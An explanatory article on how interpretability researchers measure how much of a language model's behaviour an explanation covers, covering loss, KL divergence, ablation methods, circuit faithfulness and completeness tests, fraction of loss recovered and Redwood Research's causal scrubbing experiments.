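# Measuring how much of a language model's behaviour an explanation covers

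## Language models, explanations and the ways of testing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers describe what the parts of a trained model do, then estimate how much of the model's behaviour the description accounts for, often as a percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on what they measured. A team that says it has explained 90% of a language model may mean that a simplified copy picks the same next word as the original 90% of the time on some collection of texts. It may also mean that the copy keeps 90% of the improvement that one layer makes to the model's predictions.

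Published figures vary in this way. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported a figure of 79% for the contribution of a single layer in a very small model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scored one explanation of activity inside GPT-4 at 98.2% on one scale and 10% on another.

### Tokens, loss and KL divergence

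A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, the word "Pattern" is two tokens, "P" and "attern". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Given some text, a language model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

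Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Suppose that a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7, "John" 0.2 and "the" 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) If the text in fact continues with "Mary", the model's loss on that token is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 would have cost 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.61. Cross-entropy loss is the average of this quantity over all the tokens in a body of text:

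loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(actual next token) over N tokens

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.01, its loss is (0.36 + 0.69 + 4.61)/3, or about 1.89 nats. The third token accounts for four fifths of that. A lower loss is better. A model that gave each of 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71 nats, the same as if it always gave the right token a probability of about one in fifteen.

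Loss compares a model with a text. To compare one model with another, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution Q lies from a distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all tokens x

Let P be the distribution above, and let a simplified copy of the model give "Mary" 0.5, "John" 0.4 and "the" 0.1. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln 1, or about 0.10 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the text continues with "the", both models have a loss of 2.30 nats on that token, so the loss does not show that they give "Mary" and "John" different probabilities.

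### What goes on inside the model

Between the input and the output, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token and changes it layer by layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the input. Training fixes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how each part of the model transforms what it receives.

The models in this research are transformers, whose layers usually have two components. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token position separately, using hundreds or thousands of simple units called neurons. Both components add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers take as input. At the end, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. GPT-2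 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and a standard test subject, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation, even though they seem the obvious choice. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Much of the work since then has gone into finding better units.

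### The kinds of explanation

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that its discoverers say carries out one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, then

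x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a "feature") and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Almost all the strengths are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 features, among them one that fires on Arabic script. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the computation itself.

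An attribution graph shows how features lead to an output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the first letter of each word, to the output. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from those words and not from others. Anthropic released software for making such graphs, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), described them as revealing the model's steps "(partially)".

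Other researchers decompose the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token position. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has roughly eight billion parameters. Their main comparison, however, covers only one weight matrix in each model.

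Finally, an explanation can be a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote descriptions of single neurons and tested, among other things, how well the descriptions predict when a neuron fires. Researchers are using neurons again, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give one reason. They report that a neuron that fires on many unrelated inputs seldom contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once, doing so in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

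Some researchers no longer aim to explain models completely. Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced several of these methods, long aimed mainly to decompose models fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work that can help with AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months.

### Testing an explanation by replacement

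If an explanation of part of a model is precise enough, researchers can test it by building a replacement model in which the explanation's version of that part substitutes for the original. They run both models on the same texts and compare the outputs by loss, by KL divergence or by how often the most likely token is the same. The closer the outputs, the better the explanation does on the test. Many researchers then convert the replacement model's loss into a percentage, on a scale that runs from the loss of some baseline to the loss of the original model.

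The results of a replacement test depend heavily on how much of the model is replaced. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with their autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with transcoders and left the attention heads alone. This is a harder test because each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. Their replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To leave out easy tokens, they kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so the share on ordinary text could be quite different.

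To study single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also built a version that adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but this is no evidence for the explanation, because the correction would produce an exact match even if the transcoders were poor. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may still work by different mechanisms.

Even without a correction, close outputs do not show that an explanation is right. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for having found the model's real mechanisms. Their replacement model has a loss of 2.72 when all the pieces are on, against 2.71 for the original. When they keep only the pieces they rate as clearly important on each input, the loss rises to 3.02. The main point of their explanation is that a few pieces are enough at any one time, so 3.02 is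 a better measure of its success than 2.72.

Written descriptions are harder to test in this way, because someone or something has to turn the words back into activations. Bricken and colleagues considered having a large language model do it for each feature at each token. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

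### Three ways of removing a part

To test a circuit, researchers keep the parts that belong to it and remove the contribution of every other part, which is called ablation. The later layers still need a number in place of an ablated part's output, so researchers have to choose one.

Imagine a part that outputs a single number. On four prompts it outputs 9, 9, 11 and 11. The next layer subtracts 10 and uses the result: +1 favours "Mary" and −1 favours "John". On the last prompt the part outputs 11, so the model leans towards "Mary". Here is what each kind of ablation does on that prompt:

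| Ablation | Number supplied | Result after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 |
| Mean ablation | 10 (the average) | 0 |
| Resampling ablation | 9, 9 or 11 (from another prompt, at random) | −1 or +1 |

Zero ablation produces a push towards "John" ten times stronger than any in normal running, because the next layer relies on the part's output being about 10, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues give this as a likely cause of their noisy results from zero ablation, and they used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation keeps the constant 10 and removes the difference between 9 and 11, which is the only information the part carries, but the part never outputs exactly 10.

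Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. When researchers call a part of a model unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that matters for the task, not that the model would run just as well without it. Resampling tests this directly by replacing the part's value with its value on another input, so the later layers still receive an ordinary value.

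An average also depends on its inputs. In every sentence of the Mary and John type, one name occurs twice. An average over such sentences would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, which the model uses to find the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Some researchers look for the most damaging ablation they can find. Bushnaq and colleagues use an optimisation procedure to choose how far to turn down each piece that their method rates as unimportant. For the same explanation of the same model, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25.3 after 160. They doubt that an explanation ought to withstand every such attack.

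### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues introduced. Each sentence names two people, repeats one of the names as the giver of an object, and stops just before the name of the receiver. The correct next token is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

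Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and ranks the correct name above the other in 99.3% of sentences. The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the model can rank "Mary" above "John" but below a word such as "the".

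According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the answer in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. Mean-ablating all the attention heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's score.

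The 87% figure is for one measure on sentences from 15 templates. It also depends on the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in full while they ablated only attention heads. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% includes work that the circuit does not explain. Ablation can also change what the remaining parts do. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they removed the name movers, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying.

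## What coverage means, and how it differs from accuracy and completeness

The coverage of an explanation is the share of a model's behaviour, over a stated input distribution, that the explanation reproduces within a stated tolerance. To turn this into a number, researchers have to fix four settings:

- the behaviour measured, such as the most likely next token, the whole distribution over next tokens or the gap between two logits
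- the input distribution, which is the set of inputs and the weight that each one gets
- the tolerance, or how far the explanation's output may differ from the model's and still count as a match
- the zero point, which is the result that counts as explaining nothing

In the simplest case, researchers count matches:

coverage = the sum of w(x) × match(x) over all inputs x

Here w(x) is the weight of input x, and the weights add up to 1. The function match(x) is 1 if the two outputs are within the tolerance and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 means there are no matches.

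Wang and colleagues used different settings to get their 87% for indirect object identification. Their zero point is a logit difference of zero, at which both names are equally likely. They had no per-sentence tolerance because they averaged the scores before comparing them.

### An example with three kinds of input

Suppose that 90% of the inputs to a model are prose, 9.9% are code and 0.1% are risky requests, such as questions about making a weapon. Researchers build a replacement model from their explanation and check whether it has the same most likely next token as the original.

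| Inputs | Share of inputs | Agreement | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90% | 96% | 86.40 points |
| Code | 9.9% | 80% | 7.92 points |
| Rare risky requests | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 points |
| All inputs | 100% | | 94.33% |

Coverage is 94.3%. Giving the three groups equal weight would lower the same explanation's coverage to 62%. Also accepting the original model's second choice as a match would either raise coverage or leave it unchanged.

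The choice of zero point matters most when the model nearly always does the same thing. Suppose a model refuses all risky requests and nothing else, and those requests make up 0.1% of inputs. The claim "this model never refuses" then matches the model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs but explains nothing about refusal. If researchers used that claim as the zero point, it would score zero.

The choice of inputs affects real scores too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 on several kinds of sentence. One circuit, found on sentences with filler, scored 0.33 on two-person sentences and −0.18 on three-person ones. All the circuits in this comparison scored low, so a better circuit's scores might vary less.

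In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a general definition of approximate agreement between a model and a simpler description of it. The definition leaves open how to measure similarity, how likely each test is, and which statistic summarises the results. They argue that the right choice depends on the use, and that safety may require an explanation to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input but not on others.

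One of their examples shows how much the choice of statistic matters. A model adds two whole numbers, and a simpler description of it rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. The description's result is compared with the model's answer, rounded down in the same way. For 12 + 25, the model's answer of 37 rounds down to 30, and the description also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the model's answer of 42 rounds down to 40, but the description still gives 30. The description is exactly right for 55% of pairs and off by 10 for the other 45%, so the average error is 4.5, although no pair has an error of that size.

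### Counting matches and averaging scores

Researchers can count the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model agree, or measure how much of an average score the explanation retains. The two methods can rank explanations in opposite orders. The table gives invented logit differences for four sentences of the Mary and John type. A positive number means "Mary", the correct name, has the higher logit.

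| | Model | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Sentence 2 | 6 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Sentence 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sentence 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Share of average score retained | | 93% | 25% |
| Share of sentences with the same name ahead | | 50% | 100% |

Explanation A retains 93% of the score because its overshoot on two sentences offsets its errors on the other two. Explanation B always puts the right name ahead, but by a much smaller margin than the model does. Both percentages are correct, but readers need the count to know which name the model will choose and the score to know where its confidence comes from. Researchers can stop errors from cancelling by averaging the absolute difference between the model and the explanation on each input.

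*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher examined such cases in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) and concluded that most are harmless. In one task, on subject–verb agreement, they change "The books on the table" to "The book on the table" and measure how far the model's probability shifts from plural to singular verbs. A circuit's faithfulness on that pair is its shift divided by the full model's shift, so the ideal value is 1. Unfaithfulness is the distance from 1.

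In an invented example, if the model's shift is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.76, the gap is 0.04 and unfaithfulness is 0.05. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is still 0.04, but unfaithfulness is 4. Wu and colleagues found that very bad scores tend to occur where the full model's shift is small, and they attribute these scores largely to dividing by that shift. This is reassuring for readers who care about the size of the error, but less so for those who need to know which answer the model gives, since a small error can reverse a close decision.

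### Accuracy and precision

Accuracy is how often a model gives the right answer, while coverage is how much of the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, an explanation accounts for. GPT-2 small rates the wrong name as more likely than the correct one in 0.7% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues generated. An explanation that always chose the correct name would be more accurate than the model, but it would not account for any of those mistakes.

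Precision is the share of an explanation's predictions that are right. It differs from coverage when an explanation makes no prediction for some inputs. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how often they are right when they do. It adds effort as a third property.

The same three researchers later built a method that reports both numbers. In *Anchors* (2018), an explanation is a rule that is enough to fix the model's prediction. For a model that classifies film reviews, one rule is that a sentence with the words "not" and "bad" gets the label "positive". The rule gives no prediction for sentences without those words. For a rule A:

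precision(A) = the probability that the model gives the rule's prediction, among inputs to which A applies

coverage(A) = the probability that A applies to an input

The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Single rules were precise but covered few inputs. For a simple model that predicts people's income, the average rule had a precision of 95.6% and a coverage of 10.7% on test data. For a neural network that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, the figures were 93.4% and 1.1%. A set of rules covers more inputs than a single rule, and in one case Ribeiro and colleagues report, ten well-chosen rules covered about half of them.

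They also asked 26 people to predict what models would do on new cases, and let them answer "I don't know". The table shows the results for the income data. LIME, the comparison method, gives a weight to each feature of an input.

| Explanation seen | Share of cases answered | Share of answers that were right | Share of all cases predicted correctly (the product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
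| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |

People who saw the LIME explanation predicted the largest share of all cases correctly, and people who saw the anchor did no better than those who saw no explanation. But people who saw the anchor made no mistakes when they answered, while those who saw LIME got almost a third of their answers wrong. A coverage figure that counts only correct predictions misses this difference, because it treats a wrong prediction the same as an "I don't know".

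A replacement model produces an output for every input, so its coverage and precision are the same number. In the example with three kinds of input, both are 94.3%. If the researchers restricted their explanation to prose, coverage would fall to 86.4% and precision would rise to 96%. They would also know that they had no explanation for the risky requests, whereas the unrestricted version gives them one that is wrong nine times out of ten.

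In the wider literature on explainable AI, coverage often has a looser meaning. The online catalogue of evaluation methods that accompanies *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 papers, defines it as the fraction of inputs for which a method gives a valid result. When the explanation is a set of rules, an input can count as covered if at least one rule applies to it, even if that rule's prediction is wrong.

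### Faithfulness to the model's internal steps

In research on circuits, faithfulness usually means that the circuit's output is close to the full model's, so a faithfulness score on stated inputs is a kind of coverage figure. Other researchers use the word in a stronger sense, calling an explanation faithful only if it describes how the model actually reaches its output. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if their internal workings differ.

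An interchange intervention tests those internal workings. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) train GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the model first adds X and Y and then adds Z. To test it, they look for directions in the residual stream that could carry the sum of X and Y. On the input 4 + 2 + 8, that sum should be 6. They replace the activity along those directions with the activity from 3 + 9 + 7, where the sum is 12. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now output 12 + 8 = 20. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy, which they use as their measure of faithfulness. If both inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and the test only compares outputs.

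In the model's middle layers, each hypothesis about a partial sum passed some swaps and failed others. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a 70% success rate in such a case would mean that the hypothesis is mostly right or that it is a misleading account of the whole process. They solve this by letting different hypotheses apply to different inputs.

For each hypothesis, they test pairs of inputs in both directions and rank the inputs by how well their swaps succeed. They then add inputs to a group, starting with the highest-ranked, as long as the group's success rate stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no hypothesis go to a trivial one, which is that the model adds all three numbers at once. The trivial hypothesis passes every test because it makes no claim about intermediate steps.

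Pîslar and colleagues use "strength" to mean the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial hypothesis. Strength is a form of coverage, and it falls as the required faithfulness rises. Their clearest figures come from a second task, in which the model evaluates short logical expressions and there are only 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, both single and combined hypotheses covered all the inputs. In the addition task, which has 1,000 inputs, combinations also covered more than single hypotheses at thresholds of 90% and above, but not at 80%.

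A strength figure therefore means little without its threshold, because the same hypothesis can cover all inputs at an 80% threshold but only half of them at 100%. The search also uses the test results to choose each group. This works when researchers can list every input, but for open-ended text they would need a way to tell in advance which hypothesis applies to a new input.

### Completeness and minimality

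Coverage concerns a model's inputs and outputs, whereas completeness concerns its parts. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. An explanation that describes only one circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. But it is incomplete, and disabling that circuit would not switch the behaviour off because the other would still work.

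"Interpretability in the Wild" defines three criteria for a circuit C in a model M. F is the average logit difference, and K is a set of parts that researchers remove from both the circuit and the model.

- **Faithfulness:** the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small.
- **Completeness:** the gap between F(M without K) and F(C without K) is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

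The extra set K in the minimality test allows for backup heads, which can hide the effect of removing a single part.

The 87% faithfulness score for Wang and colleagues' circuit corresponds to a gap of 0.46. Completeness was harder to test, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. Then they built up sets one part at a time, choosing each part to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score and matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence. So the circuit matches the model well while both are intact, but removing some parts affects the two very differently.

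They also tested a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who chose between the two circuits by coverage alone would pick the less complete one.

Completeness also depends on the inputs. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small handles subject–verb agreement with almost entirely different circuits for two groups of sentence templates. A circuit that is complete for one group could miss nearly everything the model uses for the other. Even on a single set of inputs, different circuits can qualify as faithful under the definition in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which requires a circuit to stay within a set tolerance on a task.

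When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for minimality, they found that every head in it could change the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference. Some heads therefore contribute very little.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits. Two are synthetic, meaning that researchers wrote the algorithm and compiled it into a transformer. The other four come from trained models: the indirect object circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

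The strictest tests check three properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them.

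| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object identification | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still have high coverage. The test counts how often the circuit scores above or below the model, but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would therefore fail, while one that scored far too high on half of the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass.

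The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every head matters, because Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and chose a favourable set K for each, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections in an otherwise intact circuit.

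Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their good scores were not due to chance. Removing any of the four circuits from its model did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

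Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear violation, which could also happen because the test is too weak to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real violations.

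## How the fraction of loss recovered is calculated

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders commonly report how well the replacement model predicts text as a fraction of loss recovered:

fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − replacement loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The fraction of loss recovered is the reduction in loss from the baseline to the replacement model, divided by the reduction from the baseline to the original model. A replacement model with the same loss as the original scores 100%, and one with the same loss as the baseline scores 0%.

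Suppose that the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and the replacement model has a loss of 2.2. The score then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Fraction of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.8 / 10 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.8 / 2 | 90% |
| 2.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 60% |

The replacement model is the same in all three rows. Its loss is 0.2 nats higher than the original's, so it typically gives the right token about 18% less probability. To score 98%, it would need a loss of 2.04 with a baseline of 4, or 2.01 with a baseline of 2.5. Readers need to know the original and baseline losses to calculate the 0.2-nat difference from the percentage.

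A baseline loss of 12 is also higher than the loss of 10.8 from giving every token the same probability, so guessing with no knowledge of the text would score 12% on this scale.

### Zero ablation as the baseline for autoencoders

Very high baselines occur in practice because researchers usually get the baseline from zero ablation. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers run a model three times on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens held out from the autoencoder's training. The first run is normal. In the second, they set the residual stream at one layer to zero. In the third, they replace it with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They then put the three losses into the formula. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), *SAEBench* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) use the same kind of baseline.

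The residual stream carries everything that the earlier layers have passed on, so setting it to zero leaves the later layers with no information about the text. Gao and colleagues object that the resulting loss is so high that even a very poor explanation can get a high score. Their own autoencoder scores 98.2% on this scale, but they prefer to convert the loss into an equivalent amount of training compute. Bricken and colleagues also used zero ablation to get their 79%, but they removed only the MLP, so information could still flow around it. The gap between 79% and 98.2% is therefore weak evidence of which autoencoder is better.

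Other researchers use mean ablation for the baseline. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that scores with a zero-ablation baseline are not comparable with scores with a mean-ablation baseline.

A similar problem affects variance explained, which is the share of the variation in a model's activations that an autoencoder reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, because a few activations are extremely large, and the autoencoders reproduce that direction almost perfectly. They miss 33% of the variance in the other directions, but those directions hold only about 0.11% of the total, so the score drops by just 0.04 percentage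 points. Zero ablation similarly inflates the fraction of loss recovered by adding a large, easy improvement to the bottom of the fraction.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about how a model computes its answers. The result is a fraction of loss recovered, measured against a baseline that doesn't involve zeros.

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the model, in which each node is a computation and the arrows into it show where its inputs come from. The second is a simpler graph that people can understand. The third matches each node in the simpler graph to a node in the model's graph.

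In Redwood's main example, each input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label that the model has to predict. Parts A, B and C of the model feed into part D, which determines the prediction. The hypothesis is as follows:

- A checks whether the first number is greater than 3.
- B checks whether the second number is greater than 3.
- D checks whether at least one of these is true.
- C and the third number do not matter.

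If this explanation is right, two kinds of swap should leave the model's performance unchanged. First, researchers can replace a part's activation with its activation on another input that gives the same result for that part's check. For example, they can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Second, they can replace anything irrelevant with its value on any other input. This applies to C and to the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

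The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at the same time, working backwards from the output. One round might go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label.
2. D's check is true for this input. Draw another input for which it is true, say (2, 9, 1).
3. For (2, 9, 1), A's check is false and B's is true. For A, draw an input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (1, 7, 8). For B, draw one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 5).
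4. Give A the first number 1 and give B the second number 4. Take their other inputs, and the activation of C, from random examples.
5. Run D on the results and calculate the loss against the label from step 1.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many rounds. If the hypothesis is correct, this average should equal the original loss, even though the model may not have received any of the numbers in the reference input. Researchers use the simpler graph only to decide which swaps to allow, so a wrong account of how A performs its check can pass if it gives the same answers.

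The method also depends on the data. If a hypothesis allows swaps only between texts that have the same names in the same positions, there may be no second text to swap with, in which case the hypothesis goes untested.

For the baseline, Redwood Research shuffle the labels, so that each of the model's outputs is scored against the label of a randomly chosen input. This represents the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The resulting loss is higher than that of a cautious guess, because the model is as confident as before but now often wrong. Redwood chose this baseline because they wanted to explain both the model's guesses and its confidence in them.

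They warn that the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction". In the example with losses of 2.0 and 4.0, a scrubbed loss of 1.9 would score 105% and a scrubbed loss of 4.5 would score −25%. Scores can be too high when a hypothesis leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, like the heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name in the Mary and John sentences. Scrubbing removes the influence of these parts, which lowers the loss and raises the score.

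Redwood treat the percentage as an aid for comparing losses. They tested explanations of how a two-layer model performs induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their first hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss, and a revised one that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86%. Both figures use the same baseline and dataset, so they are good evidence that the second hypothesis is better, but they do not show that 14% of the mechanism is still missing.

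### The bracket-balance experiment

Redwood's other test was on a small transformer that reads a string of up to 40 brackets and decides whether they balance. On random strings the model was right 99.99% of the time and had a loss of 0.0003. Redwood hypothesised that the model makes two checks, with two attention heads testing whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third head testing whether any opening bracket is left unclosed.

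The researchers first tested the claim about which heads make which check, then added claims about where the heads get their information. The loss with shuffled labels was 4.30. The table shows their results and the scores that the same losses would give with a constant guess as the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered, shuffled-label baseline (4.30) | Recovered, constant-guess baseline (0.573) |
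|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads make the two checks | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| The same, plus the inputs to the first check | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| The same, plus the inputs to the second check only | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The constant guess ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26, because 26% of the strings balance. Its loss is −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74), or 0.573, which is less than half the loss of the full explanation. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would score 87%.

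The shuffled-label loss is high because the model gives one label a probability near 1 for every string. After shuffling, its predictions are wrong 39% of the time, and the loss on each mistake averages about 11 nats. A guess that never gives a label a probability near 1 avoids these large losses, so it recovers most of the loss without any information about how the model works.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, pointed out the comparison in a comment on the results. (He gives the score as 80% in one place, but the losses in Redwood's table give 72%.) He argued that the explanation was still meaningful, because the scrubbed model remains very confident and its mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss. He expected that a simple rescaling of its outputs, fitted to the data, would do much better than the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this prediction some support. The scrubbed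 model classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74%. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the research, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about a worse-than-constant score without a very thorough justification.

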